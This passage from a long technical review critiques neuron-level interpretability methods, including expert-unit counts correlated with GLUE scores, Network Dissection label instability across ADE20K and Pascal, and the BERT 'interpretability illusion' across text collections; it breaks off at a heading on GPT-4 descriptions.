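A single model can change these correlations substantially. Without RoBERTa-Large, the r² between expertise and the GLUE score falls from 0.89 to 0.72, while the r² for model size rises from 0.36 to 0.96. These figures were recalculated from the paper's published numbers, which also reproduce its 0.892. Model size looks like a poor predictor in the full set mainly because RoBERTa-Large does better than XLM with about half the parameters. DistilBERT has a similar influence on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. Its reported score of 90.7 is higher than BERT-Large's 87.6, and removing it raises the r² for STS-B from 0.40 to 0.81.

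### Sense and homograph experts point in opposite directions

The paper reports one correlation for the combined share, but its tables contain enough data to calculate one for each of the two kinds of concept. The calculations below use the published counts and GLUE scores for the five models.

| Measure | r with GLUE score | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Sense concepts with an expert | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Homographs with an expert | −0.96 | 0.92 |
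| Combined share | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Models with more sense experts score higher on GLUE, while models with more homograph experts score lower. The homograph count has a slightly higher r², but r² does not distinguish a positive relationship from a negative one. The threshold was chosen to maximise r², and at that threshold the homograph relationship has the opposite sign to the one that would support the claim. Suau and colleagues suggest that models better able to tell homographs apart would generalise even better, but RoBERTa-Large has the best score on every task in their comparison and the fewest homograph experts of the five models.

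The safer conclusion is that the homograph data don't support the claim, not that good models are worse at homographs. The counts range only from 15 to 17 out of 297, and three more homographs for RoBERTa-Large would make the correlation positive (r = 0.41). The labels are too unreliable for a difference of two or three concepts to mean much, especially since a small share of wrong labels could put even a perfect detector below the threshold.

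The other concepts have little effect on the combined share. Sense concepts make up 82% of the dataset, and their counts range from 14 to 197, so the combined share mostly reflects the sense count. The positive result therefore depends on the kind of concept that a keyword detector can satisfy. It may show only that models with higher GLUE scores have neurons that recognise more nouns almost without error, whatever the nouns mean in context.

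A count of expert units could vary for reasons unrelated to understanding. BERT-Base does better than DistilBERT on GLUE but has 14 sense experts to DistilBERT's 49. The study used a version of DistilBERT that ignores capital letters and a version of BERT-Base that keeps them. For BERT-Base, "Market" at the start of a sentence and "market" in the middle are different tokens, and a keyword neuron has to respond to both. In a balanced dataset, missing about 1% of the positives is enough to lower an otherwise perfect neuron's AP to 0.997, so this difference could remove many concepts from BERT-Base's count. That explanation is a guess, but scoring the uncased version of BERT-Base would show whether it is right.

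A count of keyword detectors could still be a useful predictor of how well a model generalises, perhaps because models that learn more from their training data also develop cleaner neurons for individual words. But Suau and colleagues explain the correlation by saying that generalisation is related to having many good concept experts, and that explanation would need evidence from concepts that a keyword alone can't identify.

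### The case for the measure

Even these data give the claim some support. Ranking the five models by combined share gives the same order as ranking them by GLUE score, except that DistilBERT and BERT-Base are swapped. Only five of the 120 possible orders match the GLUE ranking at least this closely, so the probability of such a match by chance would be about 4% if the threshold had been fixed beforehand. Expertise also has a higher r² than model size on all 15 GLUE measures, though size has the higher r² on both versions of SQuAD.

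The most persuasive comparison is between BERT-Large, XLM and RoBERTa-Large, which have the same number of neurons by the paper's count. Their sense counts (101, 125 and 197) rise with their GLUE scores (80.5, 83.1 and 88.5). A bigger model has more neurons to search, which could raise its best AP values without making it more capable, but the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern holds when that number is the same.

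The measure also takes fairly little compute, because it needs no fine-tuning, only one pass of the sentences through the model. Suau and colleagues estimate about six hours on one graphics processor for BERT-Base, or 45 minutes on eight. A single evaluation on SQuAD takes 24 minutes, but fine-tuning usually involves repeated runs to find good settings, and there are many tasks to test. Researchers can reuse the concept dataset for every new model and replace its sentences with better ones without changing the method.

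The idea that counting expert units measures generalisation also makes predictions that are easy to check. GPT-2 Large has the same combined share as RoBERTa-Large, 212 concepts, so the two should do about equally well. RoBERTa-Base has a share of 2.07%, so it should do worse than DistilBERT. A proper test would keep the same two thresholds and add twenty or thirty models, all fine-tuned in the same way. The scores in the 2020 comparison come from each model's own paper, and differences in testing may explain odd results such as DistilBERT's on STS-B.

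### Clean neurons and performance in other models

No direct replication of the 2020 correlation on a larger group of models seems to have been published. The closest large comparisons involve image models. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count the distinct concepts that match some unit in a layer with an IoU above 0.04. They also rotated a layer, replacing each unit's output with a mixture of all the outputs. A rotation can be undone exactly, so it loses no information and the layer is just as useful for telling images apart, but it destroys many of the matches between single units and concepts. Two networks can therefore have the same abilities and very different numbers of concept neurons. The two may still be correlated, but only because of how training happens to arrange the neurons.

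Researchers have tested whether training does arrange them this way, and the answer has depended on how many models they examined. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares nine models by showing people the images that activate a unit most and least, then asking which of two new images activates it more. With natural images as examples, the participants' success was unrelated to the models' classification accuracy. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that judges image similarity, and ran it on more than 70 million units in 835 models. Across these models, interpretability correlated negatively with accuracy, at about −0.5. A similar pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was being trained. Its units became much easier to interpret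 in the first pass through the data and then gradually harder, while accuracy kept rising.

Zimmermann and colleagues' measure differs from the AP of the best neuron for a labelled concept. They average over all units, so a model could have many excellent experts and a low average. But their result makes it hard to assume that better models generally have neurons that are easier to interpret. It is also a reason for caution about what a comparison of nine models can establish, let alone one of five.

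The picking task is also flawed because its baseline accuracy can differ between models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongest images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. These images give almost no information, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out what the unit doesn't respond to. In the 2023 study, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer leads by 27 points to 23 when scores are measured from these baselines. The automated score uses the same task, so some of the differences among the 835 models may come from differing baselines.

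Colin and colleagues designed tasks without this shortcut and found no correlation between interpretability and performance in six vision transformers, although with only six models they could easily have missed a moderate one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional image models usually have components that are less interpretable. This is closer to what we would expect from the 2020 paper. The direction of the relationship seems to depend on the measure and on which models are compared.

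*ExpertLens* (2025) uses expert neurons in language models to compare how models and people organise concepts. Model size makes little difference to the agreement. Huang, Ye and colleagues report a neuron-based predictor with a much higher correlation in *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025). They take 100 sentences in English and another language, record which neurons each sentence activates, and count how often a sentence and its translation are each other's closest match. The score has an average correlation of 0.956 with results on multilingual tests. But they calculate each correlation across languages within one model, then average over nine models. A researcher can therefore use the score to predict in which languages a given model will do well, but not which of two models generalises better. Languages with more training data would also tend to do well on both measures. The method uses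 no concept labels, so its success can't be credited to the quality of a concept dataset.

### The same experts in several languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, also used OneSeC and the expert-neuron method, but they studied generalisation in another sense, which is whether a multilingual model comes to use the same neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish, Chinese and English. They mainly studied BLOOM, a family of multilingual models whose developers released checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. They analysed the versions with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and trained their own small model on 16 languages to get more frequent checkpoints.

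They sampled 200 WordNet senses from OneSeC, including the financial sense of "bank". Each sense had 100 to 1,000 positive sentences, plus 1,000 negative sentences drawn at random from those for other concepts. They translated all the sentences into the other languages with NLLB, a machine translation model. For each concept and language, they calculated the AP of every neuron in the model's MLP layers, the parts of each block that process one token at a time.

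In the 560-million-parameter model, the AP scores for different languages agreed only weakly after 1,000 training steps and much more strongly by step 100,000, with little change after that. By the end, two languages shared on average about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept, while two random groups of 500 would share only two or three. Agreement tended to be higher between languages with the same script, which suggests that shared pieces of words contribute. But it was also high among four Dravidian languages, including Tamil and Telugu, even though each has its own script.

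The experts also changed position during training. Before training, when the weights were random, the first layer had the largest share of the top neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank point out that an untrained model can only "identify" a concept by the words its sentences have in common. Later in training, the neurons that languages shared were mostly in the middle layers. This suggests a baseline for the 2020 measure, similar to the one that changed the ranking of the two image models. A researcher could count the experts in an untrained copy of each model to find out how many concepts a network can pass on word identity alone.

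Steering gave the most striking result. Riemenschneider and Frank forced on the top 500 neurons for a concept, which they had found using only Spanish sentences, and let the model write from an empty prompt. At training step 10,000 it wrote about earthquakes mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000 it still wrote about earthquakes, but usually in English. Neurons that only promoted the Spanish word would not produce English text about earthquakes. The switch to English is weaker evidence, because English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data and the model may favour it whenever the prompt is empty. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts, but they show the subject matter only through selected examples. In one, from neurons found with Chinese earthquake sentences, the text discusses risks to a city and its infrastructure but doesn't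 mention an earthquake.

Translated concept sets make a stronger test than English sentences alone. A detector for the English token "earthquake" will not fire on a Chinese sentence, so a neuron that ranks high in both languages must respond to something the two versions share. Translation can also separate meanings that English combines. Spanish, for example, uses *banco* for a financial bank and *orilla* for the side of a river. If OneSeC has wrongly labelled a river bank as a financial one, a correct translation will not contain *banco*, so a detector for that word will miss the sentence. A sharp drop in AP from English to Spanish might therefore help find bad labels.

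Many of the accompanying cues survive translation, though. A sentence about seismology is still about seismology in Tamil, and names and numbers often stay the same. The translations also keep OneSeC's label for the original sentence, so agreement between languages cannot confirm that the label was right, and the translation model adds errors. The negatives came from other concepts, so there is no equivalent of the homograph test. The top neurons for a concept in two languages might respond to a broad topic, or to a feature common to many concepts. Comparing earthquake neurons in Spanish with neurons for other disasters in Chinese would help show how much of the overlap is specific to the concept.

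The study provides some evidence for the transfer claim, since neurons found in one language respond to the same concept in another. This evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of writing, because the sentences in every language are translations from the same encyclopaedia. The study also doesn't test whether expert counts measure how well a model generalises, because Riemenschneider and Frank chose to study neurons instead of task performance and did not compare the amount of sharing with test scores. Their checkpoints could be used for a first test, which would track expert counts and test scores through the training of one model. Successive checkpoints are too similar to count as separate models, but if test scores kept rising after the expert count had levelled off, the count could not be a reliable measure of generalisation.

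## Image neurons that change their label when the image collection changes

Suau and colleagues took all their sentences from one source, so their results can't show which neurons they would have found with another. Researchers who study image models have made the equivalent comparison by labelling the same network's neurons twice, once with each of two collections of labelled pictures. More than half of the neurons that responded clearly in both collections got very different labels.

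### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out the method behind this comparison. It applies to convolutional networks and needs no training, only one pass of the images through the network. The steps for one neuron are:

1. Record its grid of activations for every image in the dataset.
2. Find the cut-off T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
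3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image's label map, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
4. Keep the positions where the enlarged grid reaches T. These positions are the neuron's mask.
5. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the mask and the concept's labelled regions over the whole dataset.
6. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU exceeds 0.04.

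An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. A mask and labelled regions with the same total area need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks they were comparing. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether a particular neuron's label is right. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method for these small overlaps, and adds that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any neuron.

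Step 2 makes a neuron's label depend on the collection even when every annotation is correct. The mask covers about 0.5% of the total picture area, whatever the pictures show. If a concept covers a share p of that area, its IoU can be at most 0.005/p when p is above 0.5%, and at most p/0.005 when p is below 0.5%. To pass an IoU of 0.04, a concept has to cover between roughly 0.02% and 12.5% of the area. A neuron that responds more strongly to every patch of sky than to anything else could fail to get the label "sky" in a collection of landscapes, where sky might fill a third of the area, and easily get it in a collection of kitchens with windows.

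### How Broden combines its sources

Bau and colleagues built their own concept dataset, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, by merging several existing ones.

| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | region |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | region |
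| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | region |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | a program | 59,250 | pixel |

They merged labels that share a synonym, so that every class corresponds to an English word. They blocked 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", to avoid merging too many labels. They also dropped distinctions of position, like "left" and "top", and any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part marks as the left front leg of a cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". Zhou and colleagues counted 1,197 classes in total.

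The sources don't all have the same categories of label. A close-up from the texture collection has no object labels, so it would be unfair to count it against a neuron for cars. Bau and colleagues therefore compute a concept's IoU only over images with at least one label in the same category. But this means an image with any object label counts towards the score of every object. If one source labels chandeliers and another doesn't, the unlabelled chandeliers count as background.

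Suppose 100 pictures each contain a chandelier of 1,000 labelled pixels, and a neuron's mask covers 500 of those pixels in each picture and nothing else. Its IoU for "chandelier" is 0.50. Now add 100 similar pictures from a source without chandelier labels. The mask covers another 50,000 pixels, none of which count as a match, so the IoU falls to 0.33 even though the neuron responds the same way to both sets. Adding more pictures from the second source would lower the IoU further.

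Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for automatic labels in the first layer to the Broden dataset having few colours and textures. In a later layer, a neuron that people had described as detecting windows got the automatic label "chequered".

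### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet18 trained on the Places365 collection to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ran Network Dissection on its second-to-last layer with two parts of Broden separately, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

123 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off in both collections. Some of their labels differed only in wording or specificity, such as "autobus" and "bus" or "plant" and "potted plant". Ramaswamy and colleagues counted those as similar, along with looser pairs like "runway" and "airplane". They still judged the labels of 69 neurons, or 56%, to be radically different. (They give the number as 60 in the main text, but mark 69 in the full list in the appendix.) One neuron's label changed from "tent" to "bus", another's from "washer"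 to "bicycle", and a third's from "bathtub" to "cat".

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons, which could show a different concept in each collection, don't account for the label changes. They scored each of the 69 neurons on both labels in both collections, and only seven exceeded 0.04 for both labels in the same collection.

The check is weakened because the two collections use different names. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 have an IoU of exactly 0.0 for that label on ADE20K. ADE20K's labels include "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zeros are presumably scores for names that ADE20K doesn't use. This can't explain why the labels changed, since "autobus" was a candidate on ADE20K and another concept scored higher. But it means nobody has reported whether these neurons also respond to ADE20K's buses.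 Neuron 309, for example, gets "washer" on ADE20K with an IoU of 0.109 and "bus" on Pascal with 0.065, so its IoU for ADE20K's buses could be anything up to 0.109.

### Following neuron 239 through both collections

Neuron 239 avoids the naming problem, because both of its labels exist in both collections.

| Collection | IoU for "pool table" | IoU for "horse" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 0.069 | 0.011 | pool table |
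| Pascal | 0.0 | 0.171 | horse |

On ADE20K, the neuron's score for "pool table" passes the cut-off and its score for "horse" falls well short. On Pascal, its score for "horse" is one of the higher ones in the list, and its mask doesn't overlap the pool tables at all. The ADE20K result alone would give a reader no reason to suspect that the neuron responds to horses.

A neuron that behaves identically in both collections could produce this pattern. Suppose it responds most strongly to horses, next most strongly to pool tables, and weakly to everything else, and that its mask must cover 0.5% of the area in each collection. In one collection, horses cover 0.5% of the area, so the mask consists entirely of horses and has an IoU of 1 for "horse" and 0 for "pool table". In the other, horses cover 0.01% and pool tables 0.1%, so the mask includes all the horses and pool tables and much else. Its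 IoU is now 0.02 for "horse" and 0.20 for "pool table". The method therefore labels the neuron a pool table neuron, although it responds more strongly to horses than to pool tables in both collections.

These areas are invented, and real overlaps are much lower, but the example shows why a neuron that responds to a concept can still score below 0.04 if the concept is rare. How often a concept appears varies a lot between the two collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences caused the labels to change.

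Neuron 239 may instead respond to something horses and pool tables have in common, perhaps a broad body on four legs. Neuron 185, whose label changes from "chair" to "horse", would fit this guess. A researcher could test both explanations by putting equal numbers of horses, pool tables, chairs and cows into one collection and using a single cut-off for all of them. Without that test, each label is acceptable as a separation claim about its own collection but doesn't support the encoding claim.

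The pictures also differ in composition. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20K show the whole room. To measure how well each collection represents the network's training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's final layer and retrained it to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20K, but only 63.7% with Pascal. They recommend choosing a collection that resembles the training data, which would favour ADE20K here. This is sensible for describing what a neuron does in familiar pictures, but such a collection has the same gaps as the training data, so it can't show how the neuron will respond to anything unfamiliar.

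### Concept vectors and concepts that are hard to learn

The dependence extends beyond single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors, which use a whole layer at once. Each vector is a direction in activation space, given by the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognise a concept from the layer's activations. They trained classifiers separately on each collection for 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the images, then compared the two directions for each concept by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

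The ADE20K and Pascal classifiers for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.087, ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". Yet the classifiers worked well on their own collections. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random picture with the concept above a random one without it, averaged 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal. The two "rock" classifiers had AUCs of 92.6% and 82.8%, even though their directions were nearly perpendicular.

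Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired ADE20K and Pascal vectors are on average a little more alike than chance. It is harder to tell how much of their difference comes from the image collections. When many neurons carry overlapping information, a classifier can separate the same pictures with quite different weights, so even two halves of ADE20K might produce vectors that don't match closely. Comparing the vectors from those halves would provide a baseline. Applying ADE20K's "rock" classifier to Pascal's pictures would also help, since different directions can pick out the same rocks.

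Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts can be harder to recognise than the classes they are used to explain. Explanations of image classifiers often assume that a network recognises simple things first and combines them, for example identifying a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a standard image network, and compared the results with how well the scene classifier recognises its 365 classes. They measured both with a normalised average precision, which treats common and rare concepts as equally frequent. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for the species.

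For "bathroom", which had a normalised AP of 43.3%, one explanation method chose the following five concepts as the most important:

| Concept | Normalised AP |
|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

All five concepts are harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined ten scenes, and each had at least one such concept among its top five. A network that is much better at recognising bathrooms than screen doors seems unlikely to identify a bathroom by first detecting a screen door.

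The comparison favours the scene classifier, however. It learned from about 1.6 million pictures and could adjust all its layers, while the concept classifiers could adjust only one layer and sometimes had little more than ten positive examples. Missing labels would also lower the concepts' scores. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor data about concepts such as screen doors rather than difficulty in recognising them. If the annotations for a concept are too sparse or inconsistent to train a classifier on a whole layer, they are also a weak basis for matching the concept to a single neuron.

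### What richer descriptions repair

Network Dissection labels each neuron with one concept, which is too simple for a neuron that responds to several. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas replaced the single concept with a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Neuron 239 could then be labeled "pool table OR horse". The search for a formula starts with the best single concepts, extends each by one concept at a time, and keeps only the few best formulas at each length.

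A formula can only combine concepts that the dataset labels, and its score also depends on how common those concepts are in the dataset. Since ADE20K has few horses, adding "OR horse" to "pool table" would barely change neuron 239's score there, and the search would probably add something more common instead. Longer formulas also bring back the problem of picking the best of many candidates. With 1,197 concepts and three connectives, about 15 billion three-concept formulas are possible. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

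Network Dissection ignores everything below the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method by La Rosa and colleagues, instead groups the activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and finds a formula for each range. A neuron that responds strongly to horses and moderately to pool tables could then get both labels, provided the collection contains enough of both. But the ranges come from the neuron's activations on that collection, so their boundaries can move when the images change.

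A neuron's weaker activations also matter to the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on every image. On average, the 0.2% of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top half accounted for 77%.

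Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on any image. One neuron's description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The same neuron also responds more weakly to dog-like animals, which methods that look only at the images that activate a neuron most would miss. To find the weights, they used either human labels or SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text fits an image. They tested each description on 10,000 images they hadn't used to create it. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 with SigLIP and 0.29 with human labels, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection.

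SigLIP's advantage over human labels is partly an artefact, because another SigLIP model made the predictions in the test. When Oikarinen and Weng used a different kind of model for the predictions, the advantage fell from 0.085 to 0.042.

They also varied the list of concepts while keeping the network, the pictures and the method the same:

| Concept list | Number of concepts | Average correlation |
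|---|---|---|
| Names of the classes in ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.338 |
| Class names, Broden labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |

The largest concept list did worse than the middle one. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the largest list is noisier and lacks some of the precise class names that help describe ImageNet pictures. The differences are modest, but they come entirely from the list, so the choice of list affects how interpretable a neuron appears.

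A weighted sum of concepts describes a polysemantic neuron better than a single word does, and testing it on new images makes chance fits less likely to mislead. But the sum doesn't separate a concept from the cues that accompany it. If every horse in the collection stands on grass, many ways of dividing the weight between "horse" and "grass" will predict the activations equally well. Oikarinen and Weng also took their test images from the same collection they used to find the weights, so their correlations can't support the claim that the weights transfer to other collections.

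### Recent work without human labels

Several newer methods reduce the need for human annotation. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) studies vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which needs only unlabelled pictures and a list of words. A model trained on images and text scores how well each word fits each picture, and CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron with the word whose scores best match the pictures that activate it most strongly. The label still depends on which pictures and words the researcher supplies.

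In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) kept the logical formulas but replaced the hand-drawn regions with ones from a segmentation model, which marks where any named concept appears in an image. They tested this on 512 neurons in a ResNet18 scene classifier, using ADE20K's images. For the weakest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.212 with the model's regions and 0.219 with the hand-drawn ones, compared with 0.079 and 0.070 for the strongest range.

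Labeling the images with a segmentation model could fix two of the faults described above. A researcher could use the same list of concepts for ADE20K and Pascal, so that "bus" meant the same thing in both, and the model would check every picture for chandeliers, not only those from one source. Repeating the 2022 comparison this way would show how many of the 69 changes remain. The list would still affect the result, because the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on it. If the list includes "cow" but not "horse", the model may label pixels showing a horse as "cow".

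Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable neurons' labels are. They drew 100 datasets at random from one image collection, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and used each to relabel the neurons of a ResNet-50. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, perhaps because Network Dissection takes into account where in the picture a concept appears.

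They also prove a bound on how far the chosen concept can fall short of the best one on the list. If there are N concepts, and n images count towards the IoU because they activate the neuron or contain the concept, then with probability at least 1 − δ

IoU(chosen) ≥ IoU(best) − 2r, where r = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

For Broden's 1,197 concepts, 500 such images and 95% confidence, 2r is about 0.21, which is larger than nearly all the scores in Ramaswamy and colleagues' list, so the bound guarantees very little there. Reducing 2r to 0.04 would take around 13,500 images. The formula describes the worst case and treats each image as a single yes or no, so actual errors are probably smaller, but it still shows that a long list of concepts needs many images.

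Yan and colleagues define stability as consistency across different datasets, but all their datasets come from the same pool. The bound also assumes the pictures are a random sample from the population the claim is about. Resampling ADE20K a hundred times would not add any new horses, so neuron 239 might get the label "pool table" nearly every time and look very stable. On Pascal, it might look just as stable with the label "horse". Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an X-ray model that appears to detect a cloudy area in the lung but responds to a hospital's own markings on the image. Resampling that hospital's X-rays wouldn't expose the mistake, but testing the neuron on X-rays from a hospital with different markings could.

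Testing a label on pictures from another source is more informative. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) proposed labels for 64 neurons using the scene collection SUN2012, then tested them on pictures from Google Images. It confirmed a label if at least 80% of the pictures of that concept activated the neuron, and 32 neurons passed. The same procedure with ADE20K had confirmed 19, but on a different network, so the difference can't be attributed to the collection.

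The confirmed labels are less specific than the 80% rule suggests. The neuron labeled as snowy mountains activated for 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but also for 53% of other pictures. If snowy mountains made up half of a collection, about 64% of the pictures that activated the neuron would show them. If they made up 1% of the collection, fewer than 2% would.

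## Language-model neurons described from their strongest examples

Researchers usually look for concepts in a language model's neurons by reading the sentences that activate each neuron most. This method needs no labels or prepared list of concepts, so a missing label can't affect the result. But the sentences can only come from the text the researcher chose, and in 2021 a group at Google found that a different collection of text can suggest an entirely different meaning for the same neuron.

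### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the base version of BERT without training it any further. BERT adds a special token at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the last layer's output at that token as a summary of the whole sentence. The output consists of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of them as a neuron. They compared four collections:

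| Collection | Sentences | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | 164,246 | Questions from the website Quora |
| QNLI | 58,645 | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset |
| Wikipedia | 203,736 | A random sample of the encyclopaedia |
| Toronto BookCorpus | 198,085 | Sentences from online novels |

Neuron 221 is the main example. The Quora questions that activate it most strongly are about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" or "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In QNLI, the sentences that activate it most strongly begin with a date. One is about Everton's stadium plans in June 2006, and another is about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences describe people taking things out of bags and clothes, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

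A researcher with only one of these collections would be confident in a plausible description of the neuron and have no reason to look further. A single property may explain all three patterns. For example, all nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for this neuron contain a proper name, and comparing similar sentences with and without names would test whether the neuron responds to names. But none of the three descriptions supports the encoding claim.

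### How often the pattern changes

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and showed two annotators the ten sentences from one collection that activated each neuron most strongly. The annotators decided whether the sentences shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a structural feature such as length, and marked the sentences that fitted it. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten. The annotators also judged sets of ten random sentences and the ten strongest sentences for random directions, each a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 neurons. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the ten had been chosen.

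| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns turned up far more often among the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly than among random sentences, so they aren't simply imagined. But random mixtures of neurons produced them as often as single neurons did. A clear pattern in one neuron's strongest sentences is therefore not evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron to represent anything.

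Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The average would have been 1 if each neuron had kept the same pattern in every collection. They don't report how often a pattern from one collection failed to appear in another, and the average seems to come from very few neurons. They write that they annotated 25 neurons, but the counts for the four collections add up to 25, with only five for Quora, so at most five neurons can have been judged in all four.

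A second experiment was much broader. For each neuron, the researchers divided each collection's sentences into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from group to group. They tested 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every collection. Within each collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance.

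Most of these trends did not appear in the other collections. Of those in the novels, 32% appeared in the same direction in the Wikipedia sample, 29% in the Quora questions and 22% in QNLI (calculated from the published percentages). Only 1.6% of all combinations had the same trend in all four collections. That is about 25 times the share expected if the collections were unrelated, so BERT seems to have some neurons that follow a feature of language in general. The words involved were mostly common ones like "can", "is" and "was", rather than topics that people notice when they read ten sentences.

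### Why a false pattern looks convincing

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that the collections differ so much that a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from using the sentence's 768 numbers. The range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection overlapped with the range in another in only 38% of comparisons. A neuron's top sentences among the Quora questions might therefore be middling or weak by the standard of the novels.

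BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations on all its neurons. If one question about a song's meaning ranks high on neuron 221, similar questions will too, and the top ten will seem to share a concept even if the neuron has no particular connection with songs. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than where they hadn't (0.010). Both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1, so clusters of similar sentences probably contribute to the patterns without explaining all of them.

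A few odd sentences also recur among the top-ten examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The patterns still changed between collections after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

The third explanation is that people are good at finding patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

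Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections to address the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape it because its examples come from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's strongest prompts came from at least two of those datasets. It also studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper concedes that a neuron's highest activations might still all occur in one kind of text. A mixed collection only helps if the researcher checks where each example came from, because all ten of a neuron's strongest examples can come from one part of the mixture.

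### Descriptions written by GPT-4

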